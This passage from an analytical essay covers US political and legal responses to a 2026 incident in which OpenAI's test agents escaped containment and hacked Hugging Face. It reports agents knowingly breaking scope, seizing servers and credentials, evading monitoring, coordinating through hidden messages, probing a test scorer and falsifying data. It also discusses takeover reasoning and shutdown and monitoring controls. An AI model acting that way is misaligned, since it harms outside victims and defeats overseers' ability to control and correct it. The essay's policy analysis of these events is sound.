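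If TMTPost's account is right, Van Hollen also wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Under the voluntary system, OpenAI could release a model unless the government had a reason and a legal way to intervene. He wanted the company to show that Astra was monitorable enough or withdraw it. Nobody had defined "enough", and OpenAI had not disclosed its own limit, so he would first have had to choose a test. A strict test could have ruled out Astra even if it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misbehave.

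OpenAI was free to refuse all of this, but Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. Blumenthal's bill with Hawley would require disclosure before deployment, and a later Senate bill would require approval before release. The Next Web (2026) reported that the European Commission had been able since 2 August to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model.

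## Whether the letters express fear of existential risk

The Associated Press story on ABC News begins by describing the senators as "worried about the existential risk posed by new artificial intelligence products". Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The description fits Hawley with some qualification, but little evidence supports it for Van Hollen. The story leaves out Blumenthal's letter, the text of which does not express this worry.

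### What each senator wrote

Hawley did use the term "existential risk". Kapko quotes him as telling Altman that the investigation would cover the hacking "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products". The Associated Press's wording is so similar that its reporter may well have taken the phrase from Hawley and applied it to both men. Axios also quotes Hawley as writing that more experts were warning about "the existential risks of AI" and that three Anthropic researchers had that week given a "greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all human beings" within a decade.

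In each of these sentences Hawley is passing on other people's fears, and the word "allegations" stops short of endorsing them. He sounds more certain when he writes about OpenAI. International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) quotes him as calling the agents' behaviour "alarming enough", but he found it more alarming that the company knew about it and let the tests continue. The worse incidents he imagined were attacks on infrastructure, banks or utilities, which could do enormous damage without coming close to causing human extinction.

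The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* goes further than the Associated Press by attributing the investigation itself to the extinction warnings. But Hawley cited the "new, disturbing evidence" in OpenAI's own findings as his reason. When he dated his letter, those findings had been public for two weeks and the first of the warnings for one day. Kapko's reading that Hawley used the warnings to bolster an inquiry into the breach fits these facts better.

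Blumenthal mentions neither existential risk nor extinction. He comes closest when he writes that OpenAI's changes to Astra "could be detrimental to public safety". Otherwise he complains of concealment and weak oversight, and says the break-ins "could be considered a federal crime". He does use frightening language, writing for example that agents planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys. But the part of the METR and Redwood review he cites there is about agents probing the test's scorer, so an agent was probably risking its test result.

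A senator may fear extinction even if a letter about a hack doesn't mention it. In the letter, Blumenthal promotes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which is partly meant to help Congress judge whether AI could escape human control or threaten humanity's existence. At the Senate hearing with Altman in May 2023, however, Blumenthal quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman AI threatened humanity's survival and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Blumenthal said his own biggest nightmare was job losses.

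Van Hollen's reported concerns are narrower. TMTPost's summary lists Astra's reduced monitorability, its ability to carry out cyberattacks and the validity of its safety tests, but doesn't mention extinction. The Associated Press quotes nothing from him that supports its description. His reported demand for withdrawal is drastic, but concern about hacking alone could explain it.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

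The warnings Hawley cited began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". By 10 September, Fortune (2026) counted more than 150 million views.

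According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but he thought it was too weak to withstand the pressure on it, because researchers who see the hazards keep working in the belief that a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

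Two people still at Anthropic backed him within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and estimated the chance of this happening within the next decade at above 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing advanced models, wrote that AI could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" in the next few years, and that senior staff tended to be more concerned.

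Hawley attributed Hubinger's probability to all three researchers, Coxon, Marks and Hubinger. Neither Coxon nor Marks gives a probability in the posts quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Their timeframes also differ, since Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030 and Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions only two researchers, Coxon and Hubinger.

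Hubinger also qualified his estimate, writing that he thought "the risk from present models is low", according to NDTV. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same faster. Hubinger, the only person whose number Hawley cited, was therefore not saying that models like those in the July breach were about to kill anyone.

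### What kind of evidence a 10 per cent estimate is

Hubinger's figure is a judgement expressed as a number. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but there are no records of past superintelligences. The figure still has some value, though it is hard to check. With weather forecasts, anyone can check whether it rains on about 10 per cent of the days given a 10 per cent chance, but extinction could happen only once, and no one would survive to check the forecast. At best, one can check how well the same person predicts nearer events, such as how soon models will reach a particular level of ability.

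Estimates also vary widely depending on who makes them. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3 per cent among AI specialists and 0.38 per cent among forecasters with strong records on other subjects, and months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Those answers predate today's models, so they are a poor guide to the risk now, but the gap is a good reason not to treat one researcher's estimate as a measurement.

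The three posts are also not independent estimates, because the researchers had worked at the same company and Hubinger and Marks were responding to Coxon. Marks's remark about senior staff could mean that people worry more as they learn more. It could also mean that Anthropic attracts and promotes people who were already worried, since it has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety (Fortune, 2026).

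Critics argued that AI companies talk about doom to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. This explanation fits Coxon poorly, since he told Axios that he left before any of his equity had vested. The suspicion is more reasonable for Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, though saying publicly that their employer had no plan for controlling its future product would be an unusual way to promote it.

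The best reason to listen to the researchers is that they see models before the public does. Axios had talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. It thought ignoring them would be reckless, but it also called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Both judgements seem right. A senator could reasonably treat the posts as a reason to ask what the researchers had seen, but not as proof that the number was correct.

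### Three concerns in one story

The Associated Press treats existential risk and AI's potential "to elude human control" as if they were the same in the first sentence of its article. The breach itself raised a third, more ordinary concern, about computer security.

A security failure means that defences did not keep out an intruder, whether a person or an AI system. OpenAI's package server had flaws, and Hugging Face users had left working credentials in public. Loss of control means that an AI system does things its operator has not allowed and the operator fails to stop it. OpenAI lost control of its agents in this sense for days, then regained it by ending their runs. Extinction would require a loss of control that nobody could reverse and that killed everyone.

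| | Hawley | Blumenthal | Van Hollen (as reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security failure | Agents' administrator access to OpenAI's package server | Break-ins at other companies | Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | OpenAI's decision to continue tests after agents went "rogue" | Agents that "escaped containment" and evaded monitoring | Whether OpenAI can still monitor Astra |
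| Extinction | Other people's warnings | No mention | No mention |

All three senators were worried about loss of control, which is the clearest common point in their letters. In his press release, Senator Richard Blumenthal describes agents that bypassed their safeguards "to go rogue".

The distinction affects what would count as a good answer from OpenAI. Patching the server and isolating the test machines would address much of the security failure, but it would not explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack that many of them recognised as out of scope. Even if OpenAI explained that and prevented a repeat, Hubinger's worry about much more capable future systems would remain.

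### From the breach to extinction

Anyone who treats the July breach as evidence that AI may kill everyone is relying on something like these four claims:

1. AI agents will knowingly break limits even outside the unusual conditions of OpenAI's test.
2. Developers will not fix this before models become far more capable.
3. At least one such model will become too capable for people to stop.
4. A model that people cannot stop will kill everyone.

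There is fairly good evidence that the agents knowingly broke limits. Many of them acknowledged in writing that the attack was out of scope. One objection is that OpenAI had trained its internal model for persistence and removed its usual safeguards, which in preliminary experiments could prevent nearly all such attacks. But the agents on the German wiki also organised themselves without permission, and they were answering research questions, not taking a hacking test. With thousands of agents running at once, even a very low rate of such behaviour could matter.

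It is much less clear whether developers will fix it in time. Coxon's point about competition is the strongest reason for doubt, because a company that believes its rivals will not wait has less time to repair anything. Parks reported that more than two months after the breach, the model whose release OpenAI dropped still did not reliably stay within its authorisation. Dropping the release could also be evidence that OpenAI now catches such problems beforehand. Astra falsified data much less often in Apollo's tests, which suggests that training can improve conduct, though Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

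A visible failure can also make later ones less likely. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026). If the breach was that moment for AI, it could lower the risk of extinction by prompting companies and governments to act while they can still repair their mistakes.

The claim that people will be unable to stop some future model depends on how far self-improvement goes. Hubinger, who was in a position to know, wrote that it was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was only months away. One failed prediction is weak evidence against a later one, especially after three years of rapid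 progress, but it is a reason to be cautious about insiders' confidence. The breach is mixed evidence on whether people could stop such a model. People stopped the agents with ordinary measures, but only after the agents had taken over dozens of servers and OpenAI had missed several warnings.

The breach provides the least evidence about whether an unstoppable model would kill everyone. The usual argument, which researchers call instrumental convergence, is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a capable enough system would take resources and prevent people from switching it off, even if it had no hostility toward them. The July agents did something similar on a small scale when they seized servers and credentials to get a better test result. But preventing interference does not necessarily require killing eight billion people, and doing so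 would take physical means that agents on a server do not have. A system might instead take control and leave people alive, which may be one of the "similarly bad outcomes" Marks had in mind.

Because all four claims have to be true, the probability of this route to extinction is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4$$

where each $p$ is the chance that a claim is true if the ones before it are. These figures are invented, but someone who gives each claim a 60 per cent chance ends up at about 13 per cent, near Hubinger's estimate. With 30 per cent for each, the answer is 0.8 per cent. People who disagree only moderately about each claim can therefore disagree sixteenfold about extinction.

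The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much the breach should change anyone's mind. If it completely convinces the first person that agents will knowingly break limits, and the other three chances stay at 60 per cent, the total rises from 13 to about 22 per cent. That is a large increase, but the final figure still depends mostly on beliefs about future models that nobody could get from studying the breach.

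### Politics and accountability

The senators had reasons for writing that did not depend on a fear of human extinction. Hawley complained about OpenAI's managers and told Altman that the public deserved to know what had happened. Blumenthal used the breach to argue for independent audits of AI companies.

The Associated Press also writes of "election-year pressure", with the midterms due in November. It reports that Democrats were pressing for a stronger response while Trump led the opposition to one, and names Hawley's investigation as an exception to this party divide. None of the three senators was on the ballot in 2026, since Hawley had won re-election in 2024 and Blumenthal and Van Hollen in 2022. Electoral motives are still hard to rule out, because a senator can write to help party colleagues or to prepare for a later campaign.

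### How other lawmakers took the warnings

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action that week. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, said Washington needed to "wake up". Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Some proposals directly addressed loss of control, such as a bipartisan House bill to require a "kill switch" for a person to shut down an AI system.

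The senior Democrat on one House committee supported a select committee on AI, partly to spare staff the work of learning the subject, but did not believe Coxon. "I think he's wrong," the lawmaker told Solender anonymously, adding that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

Republicans were divided over the dangers of AI. Trump said on 10 September that he was not concerned about AI causing human extinction, and he later called the dangers a "hoax". Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) repeats an MS NOW report that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers took AI's risks seriously. The headline is stronger than that finding, because a lawmaker can worry about hacking or unemployment without expecting doomsday.

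Five days later, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) quoted three Republican senators who suspected the companies' motives. Ted Cruz of Texas saw large companies asking for regulation that would lock in their dominance. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered if they were creating demand for their own security products, but he also wanted them to put their engineering effort into safety. Two weeks earlier, Cruz had pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". He could consistently hold both views, since a company may exaggerate a real danger for profit.

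By late October the irritation had spread to both parties. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers and their staff wanted AI executives to stop talking about catastrophe and build their products safely. Curi's unnamed sources close to the White House and Congress thought the industry's leaders were becoming a political liability. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had complained in a letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary".

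The other lawmakers Curi quotes by name had different objections. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, thought the industry was out of touch and bad at explaining AI's value. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, objected that executives such as Altman wanted the world to accept some harm in return for the benefits. That objection doesn't accuse them of exaggerating the danger. Chris Murphy, who had joined Hawley in proposing criminal penalties for companies whose agents hack, wanted Democrats to campaign on the industry's political money and data centres, and on protecting workers and children.

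## OpenAI's replies and what Congress did next

Between 31 July and 10 August, before the three senators wrote, House members of both parties and 15 state attorneys general sent Altman letters about the breach. One of the House members, Greg Casar, published OpenAI's reply, which was a fair guide to what the senators could expect.

### What House members had obtained

Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, and Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, lead the House subcommittee on cybersecurity. In their letter of 31 July, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats posted, they asked for a briefing and expressed concern that OpenAI had not noticed and stopped its agents in real time. They also pointed out that the filters that keep a model from helping hackers can keep it from helping victims analyse an attack. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Ogles and Ramirez Request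 Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026), they wanted the briefing "as soon as possible" but set no date. Companies usually give such briefings in private, so the public might have learned nothing even from a thorough one.

Casar's letter of 10 August was more demanding. He led 28 members of Congress, according to his office's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026). They asked Altman 23 questions, by The Next Web's count, and asked OpenAI to release the agents' logs. In the text his office published, they also told Altman that Congress must hold hearings and investigate OpenAI's culpability. Hawley opened his inquiry a month later.

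OpenAI took three weeks to reply. Casar dates the reply to 31 August, while The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) gives 2 September, the day his office made it public. OpenAI referred him to its Black Hat talk, its August summary, the METR and Redwood review, and technical reports by Hugging Face and JFrog. It also told him it was working towards automatic shutdown of misbehaving agents, which it had already announced in August.

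Until that system is ready, an automated alert pages researchers and security engineers, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July responders began stopping the runs more than five hours after the alert. Under the new rule they should have paused the agents within half an hour, about two hours before agents were reading the company's stored secrets. The rule might not have helped on 27 June, when staff traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that nobody needed to stop it.

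Casar called the reply "insufficient". In the follow-up letter that House Democrats published on 2 September, he listed nine subjects on which OpenAI had left questions unanswered. Some of the questions look easy to answer, such as whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the breach, or how it had rated the two models under its Preparedness Framework before the test. Others were more awkward, including one about reports of disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests, which OpenAI had not confirmed or denied in any document. Casar also asked what had happened to the credentials and data the agents took, and whether OpenAI would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it could guarantee that nothing similar would happen again.

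His request to make the logs public was harder to justify. They probably contain working attack methods and other people's credentials, so releasing them unedited could have helped future attackers. But OpenAI could have removed the dangerous parts or let members of Congress read the logs in confidence, as it had let METR and Redwood read the agents' transcripts.

OpenAI's evasiveness was not unusual in its industry. Rep. Greg Casar had sent Anthropic similar questions about its own security lapses, and in his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) he says that Anthropic failed to fully answer most of them. He gave both companies until 15 September to try again. House Democrats also asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, for hearings on AI. In their letter, also on Casar's website, they wrote that Anthropic's models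 had left a test environment to hack others in three separate incidents, and that the company had missed the attacks for months.

### What the first group of states demanded

The 15 attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote with more legal force. In their letter dated 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General and colleagues told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including anything about staff who had asked for more safeguards. If OpenAI destroyed such records and a lawsuit followed, a court could penalise it. They also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could keep the tests under control. OpenAI had already blocked ExploitGym by then. A long halt to all such tests would have deprived the company of results it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

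Missouri, Hawley's home state, was one of the 15. These letters show that Republicans had been pressing OpenAI since the end of July, although The Next Web wrote that Hawley's investigation made the pressure bipartisan. Hawley was the first Republican senator to press the company.

Alabama then went further alone when its attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had broken the state's consumer-protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office. In one of 16 requests, he asks for the name of everyone who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test, The Next Web reports in *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The names would help investigators find witnesses. But Marshall had told OpenAI to protect whistleblowers in the letter he signed, and employees may be slower to speak up if doing so puts them on a list their employer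 has to compile.

The Next Web also mentions a broader inquiry by 42 attorneys general, which began before the breach. Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that New York's attorney general served the subpoena on the coalition's behalf on 12 June.

### Whether OpenAI answered the senators

OpenAI responded publicly on 10 September, the day Hawley's investigation became news. Its spokesperson Nate Evans said in an emailed statement to the Associated Press, which ABC News carried, that the breach was a warning and that OpenAI had already investigated it and published a detailed report. Kapko reported the same message. Evans did not address any of the senators' questions. He pointed to the August publications that Casar had found inadequate eight days earlier.

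By early December, neither an answer to Hawley's 16 questions nor a subpoena from him had become public. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered Van Hollen by 17 September or Blumenthal by 24 September. OpenAI could have answered the senators privately, and they could have decided not to publish the answers. In Hawley's case, lawyers on both sides could also have spent weeks negotiating over which documents to hand over without the public knowing.

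Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, one day before OpenAI's answers were due, so senators did not have them unless the company had replied early. The debate was largely about who should be liable when agents cause harm, which was also the subject of Hawley's bill with Chris Murphy. A different question had prompted the investigation, which was why OpenAI's managers let the tests continue.

The Next Web had warned that congressional letters "frequently produce documents that answer nothing". It thought the most useful questions were why the tests restarted, who authorised the restart, and how far up the company the late May observation went. I agree, because OpenAI had already described what the agents did, and Hawley could learn little more by asking again. OpenAI would also have found it harder to answer a short set of questions about those decisions by referring him to the August report.

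Other critics thought the investigation should be only a first step. A headline in Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026) includes the words "Only a Start". Six weeks earlier, in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), the campaign group Public Citizen had urged Congress to investigate at once and complained that the country had no legally binding standards for the safety, security and transparency of powerful AI.

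### What California obtained

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, used stronger tools than the senators did. He opened a formal investigation of the breach in September. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that he had served OpenAI with a subpoena, at about the time Hawley's deadline expired. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco.

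The lawsuit revealed a number that Congress had been asking for. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. Headwaters Wire is a small news site that labels the article AI-assisted, but the figure has better support in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026), which quotes Bonta as calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

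The total is less useful than the list of escapes Blumenthal had asked for, because it does not show how serious the incidents were. Some may have been as minor as an agent leaving a note on a server. Still, the figure suggests that the anonymous employee who told Time about earlier escapes was well informed. OpenAI may have given Bonta the figure because he had a subpoena, but a company expecting a lawsuit might also have volunteered it.

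The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses Hawley's picture of AI "going rogue" as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. At a press conference, Bonta rejected blaming machines. In effect, he answered Hawley's question about who is liable by holding OpenAI responsible.

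Bonta is relying on two old, flexible kinds of law, so he does not need a statute written for AI. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets the state seek a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The total penalty would depend heavily on how a court counted violations, which could be one per incident or one per user misled. The other claim is public nuisance, which traditionally covers harms to a whole community, such as pollution or a blocked road. If the state wins this claim, a judge can order OpenAI to remove the danger.

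The nuisance claim could again raise the question of what OpenAI's managers knew. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017), a California appeals court held companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, and proof that they had known of the hazard was important to the case. OpenAI could say it did not know its agents would attack outsiders. Bonta could reply that the company knew the models were good at hacking and had removed their safeguards on purpose. He would also have to persuade a judge that a series of escapes from a laboratory harms the public in general, not just Hugging Face and a few other victims.

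One of the state's allegations does not match OpenAI's August report. The state alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. According to the report, an alert inside OpenAI's network prompted the search, and OpenAI then told Hugging Face. In both versions, the company was several days late. Wells reports that OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying it had improved safety since the summer.

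In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball mentions reports on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. The commission can demand documents from companies without a vote in Congress. The Trump administration generally took a lighter approach, however, and companies were starting to adopt a framework under which the industry would largely regulate itself.

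### What OpenAI changed that autumn

OpenAI changed its practices several times after the breach, but no available evidence shows that the senators' letters caused any of the changes. By the time Hawley's investigation became public, the company had paused some reinforcement learning on its most advanced models for security work and promised to monitor chains of thought more widely.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes a later, longer pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause ended on the day Hawley's answers were due, but the reason OpenAI gives for it is unrelated to him. The incident is more relevant to the letters than the timing, because one of OpenAI's models had again reached a network it was not supposed to use, ten weeks after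 the breach and after repairs that OpenAI had described at length.

OpenAI then removed live internet access from frontier training altogether. It has its strongest models continually test the containment, expecting them to find holes before another model uses them. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. It has introduced safety cases for these decisions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The review before staff use is a real change because release rules alone would not have covered IM1.

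A central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would have saved time on 19 July, when responders were trying to shut down many runs. It would not have affected the June run, which continued because nobody ordered a halt. The 30-minute rule and clearer authority to stop a test matter more for that problem than a faster shutdown.

### The laws Congress considered

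LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September, the date of Hawley's and Blumenthal's letters, urging them to "act now" on regulation. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, published a plan for mandatory national rules, support for state laws, shared industry standards and global standards, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities".

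According to The Next Web, one of OpenAI's proposals would require companies to give written notice when a model bypasses security controls. If such a rule had covered internal models in May, the team that saw an agent on the internet without permission would have had an incident to report more than six weeks before the breach. The proposal's timing is somewhat suspicious, since a company under investigation has an obvious reason to appear cooperative, but the rule would impose a real burden on OpenAI, which by its own count later had more than 80 losses of control to report.

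Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was working on a safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. LaCasse's sources considered the bill the only realistic chance of a law before the midterms and said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated it. Thune's involvement mattered because the majority leader has the most control over which bills reach a vote.

Bernie Sanders's bill would go much further, banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Casar sponsored it in the House. Sanders invited senators of both parties to a closed briefing on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, one of three named authors on the METR and Redwood review. Inviting Cotra gave senators a chance to question a reviewer about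 the limits on the outside review a week before OpenAI's answers to Blumenthal were due.

By early December, members of Congress had also put forward Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes both, along with a revised FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan. All three proposals, none of which had become law by then, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

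| Proposal | Main rule | How it would have applied to the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Developers must give the Energy Department information before deploying an advanced system | Little direct effect on IM1, which OpenAI never planned to deploy |
| Sanders's bill | Ban on superintelligent AI, and a pause in advanced development until safety rules exist | Could have stopped OpenAI from training IM1 |
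| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain incidents | No help until somebody noticed the attack |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Government approval before release of an advanced model | Would cover GPT-6 Astra but probably not IM1 |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Evaluators might have seen the early warnings, and Hugging Face would have had a clearer claim |

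Hawley was the lead sponsor of the Risk Evaluation Act, which would cover systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and fine developers at least $1 million a day for violations. The Energy Department would run a testing programme and help Congress design permanent rules. The bill would have given the government more information about GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, but a developer could still have run a dangerous internal test while its products went through the programme.

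Most of the agents in the July attack were running on IM1, which OpenAI never released, so rules on release would not have covered it. Such rules are attractive because a release is easy to define and companies announce it. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to covering unreleased models, since evaluators working inside OpenAI could have asked why agents were leaving each other messages in May. They would have needed access to ordinary security alerts as well as finished models, and the authority to interrupt a test. The draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

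California had meanwhile acted on independent audits, an issue Blumenthal had raised. LaCasse reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. Under SB 813, the state will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and under AB 1405 it will set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. These laws could let auditors rely less on repeat invitations from the companies they assess, but only if the auditors also get access to the records they need.

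### What the midterms mean for the investigation

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The majority party chairs every Senate committee and subcommittee, so Hawley will lose his chairmanship and the ability to initiate a subpoena. He may remain chairman briefly after the new Congress meets, because existing committee assignments continue until the Senate agrees on new ones. When control changed in 2021, the Senate didn't agree on them until early February.

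Until then he could subpoena OpenAI, within days if Kim agreed. Senate subpoenas do not automatically lapse when a new Congress begins, since the Senate regards itself as a continuing body. But if OpenAI resisted, the new Democratic majority would decide whether to go to court.

Hawley's investigation would continue only if his successor wanted it to. Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, is the obvious candidate to replace him, although the parent committee could reorganise its subcommittees, as it did in 2025. If Kim took over and kept the present rules, he and Hawley would swap roles, and Democrats would expect to win any vote Hawley forced by objecting to a subpoena. Hawley would probably not object to a subpoena for documents he had requested himself.

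The election could help Blumenthal more than anyone else who wrote to OpenAI that week. He is the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and is in line to chair it. The subcommittee has a broad remit and long experience of getting documents from reluctant companies, and its chair has usually been able to issue subpoenas without the minority's consent. As chair, he could turn his seven questions into a formal inquiry in which a deliberate lie would be a crime. Van Hollen could become chair of the Appropriations subcommittee that funds the Commerce Department, which would give him more influence over funding for federal AI testing.

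Hawley's vote would still matter. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would almost certainly need Republican support, and few Republicans had gone as far as he had in proposing penalties for AI companies. Trump could also veto a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends, so Hawley and Blumenthal would have to reintroduce even the Risk Evaluation Act.

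Casar and his House colleagues will no longer need a Republican Speaker's agreement to hold hearings. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*). LaCasse reports that Democrats had been preparing since September for a select committee on AI with its own subpoena power. Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California led the effort, and the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it. The main obstacle was likely to be other Democrats, because members of existing committees would have to share their authority over AI with the new one.
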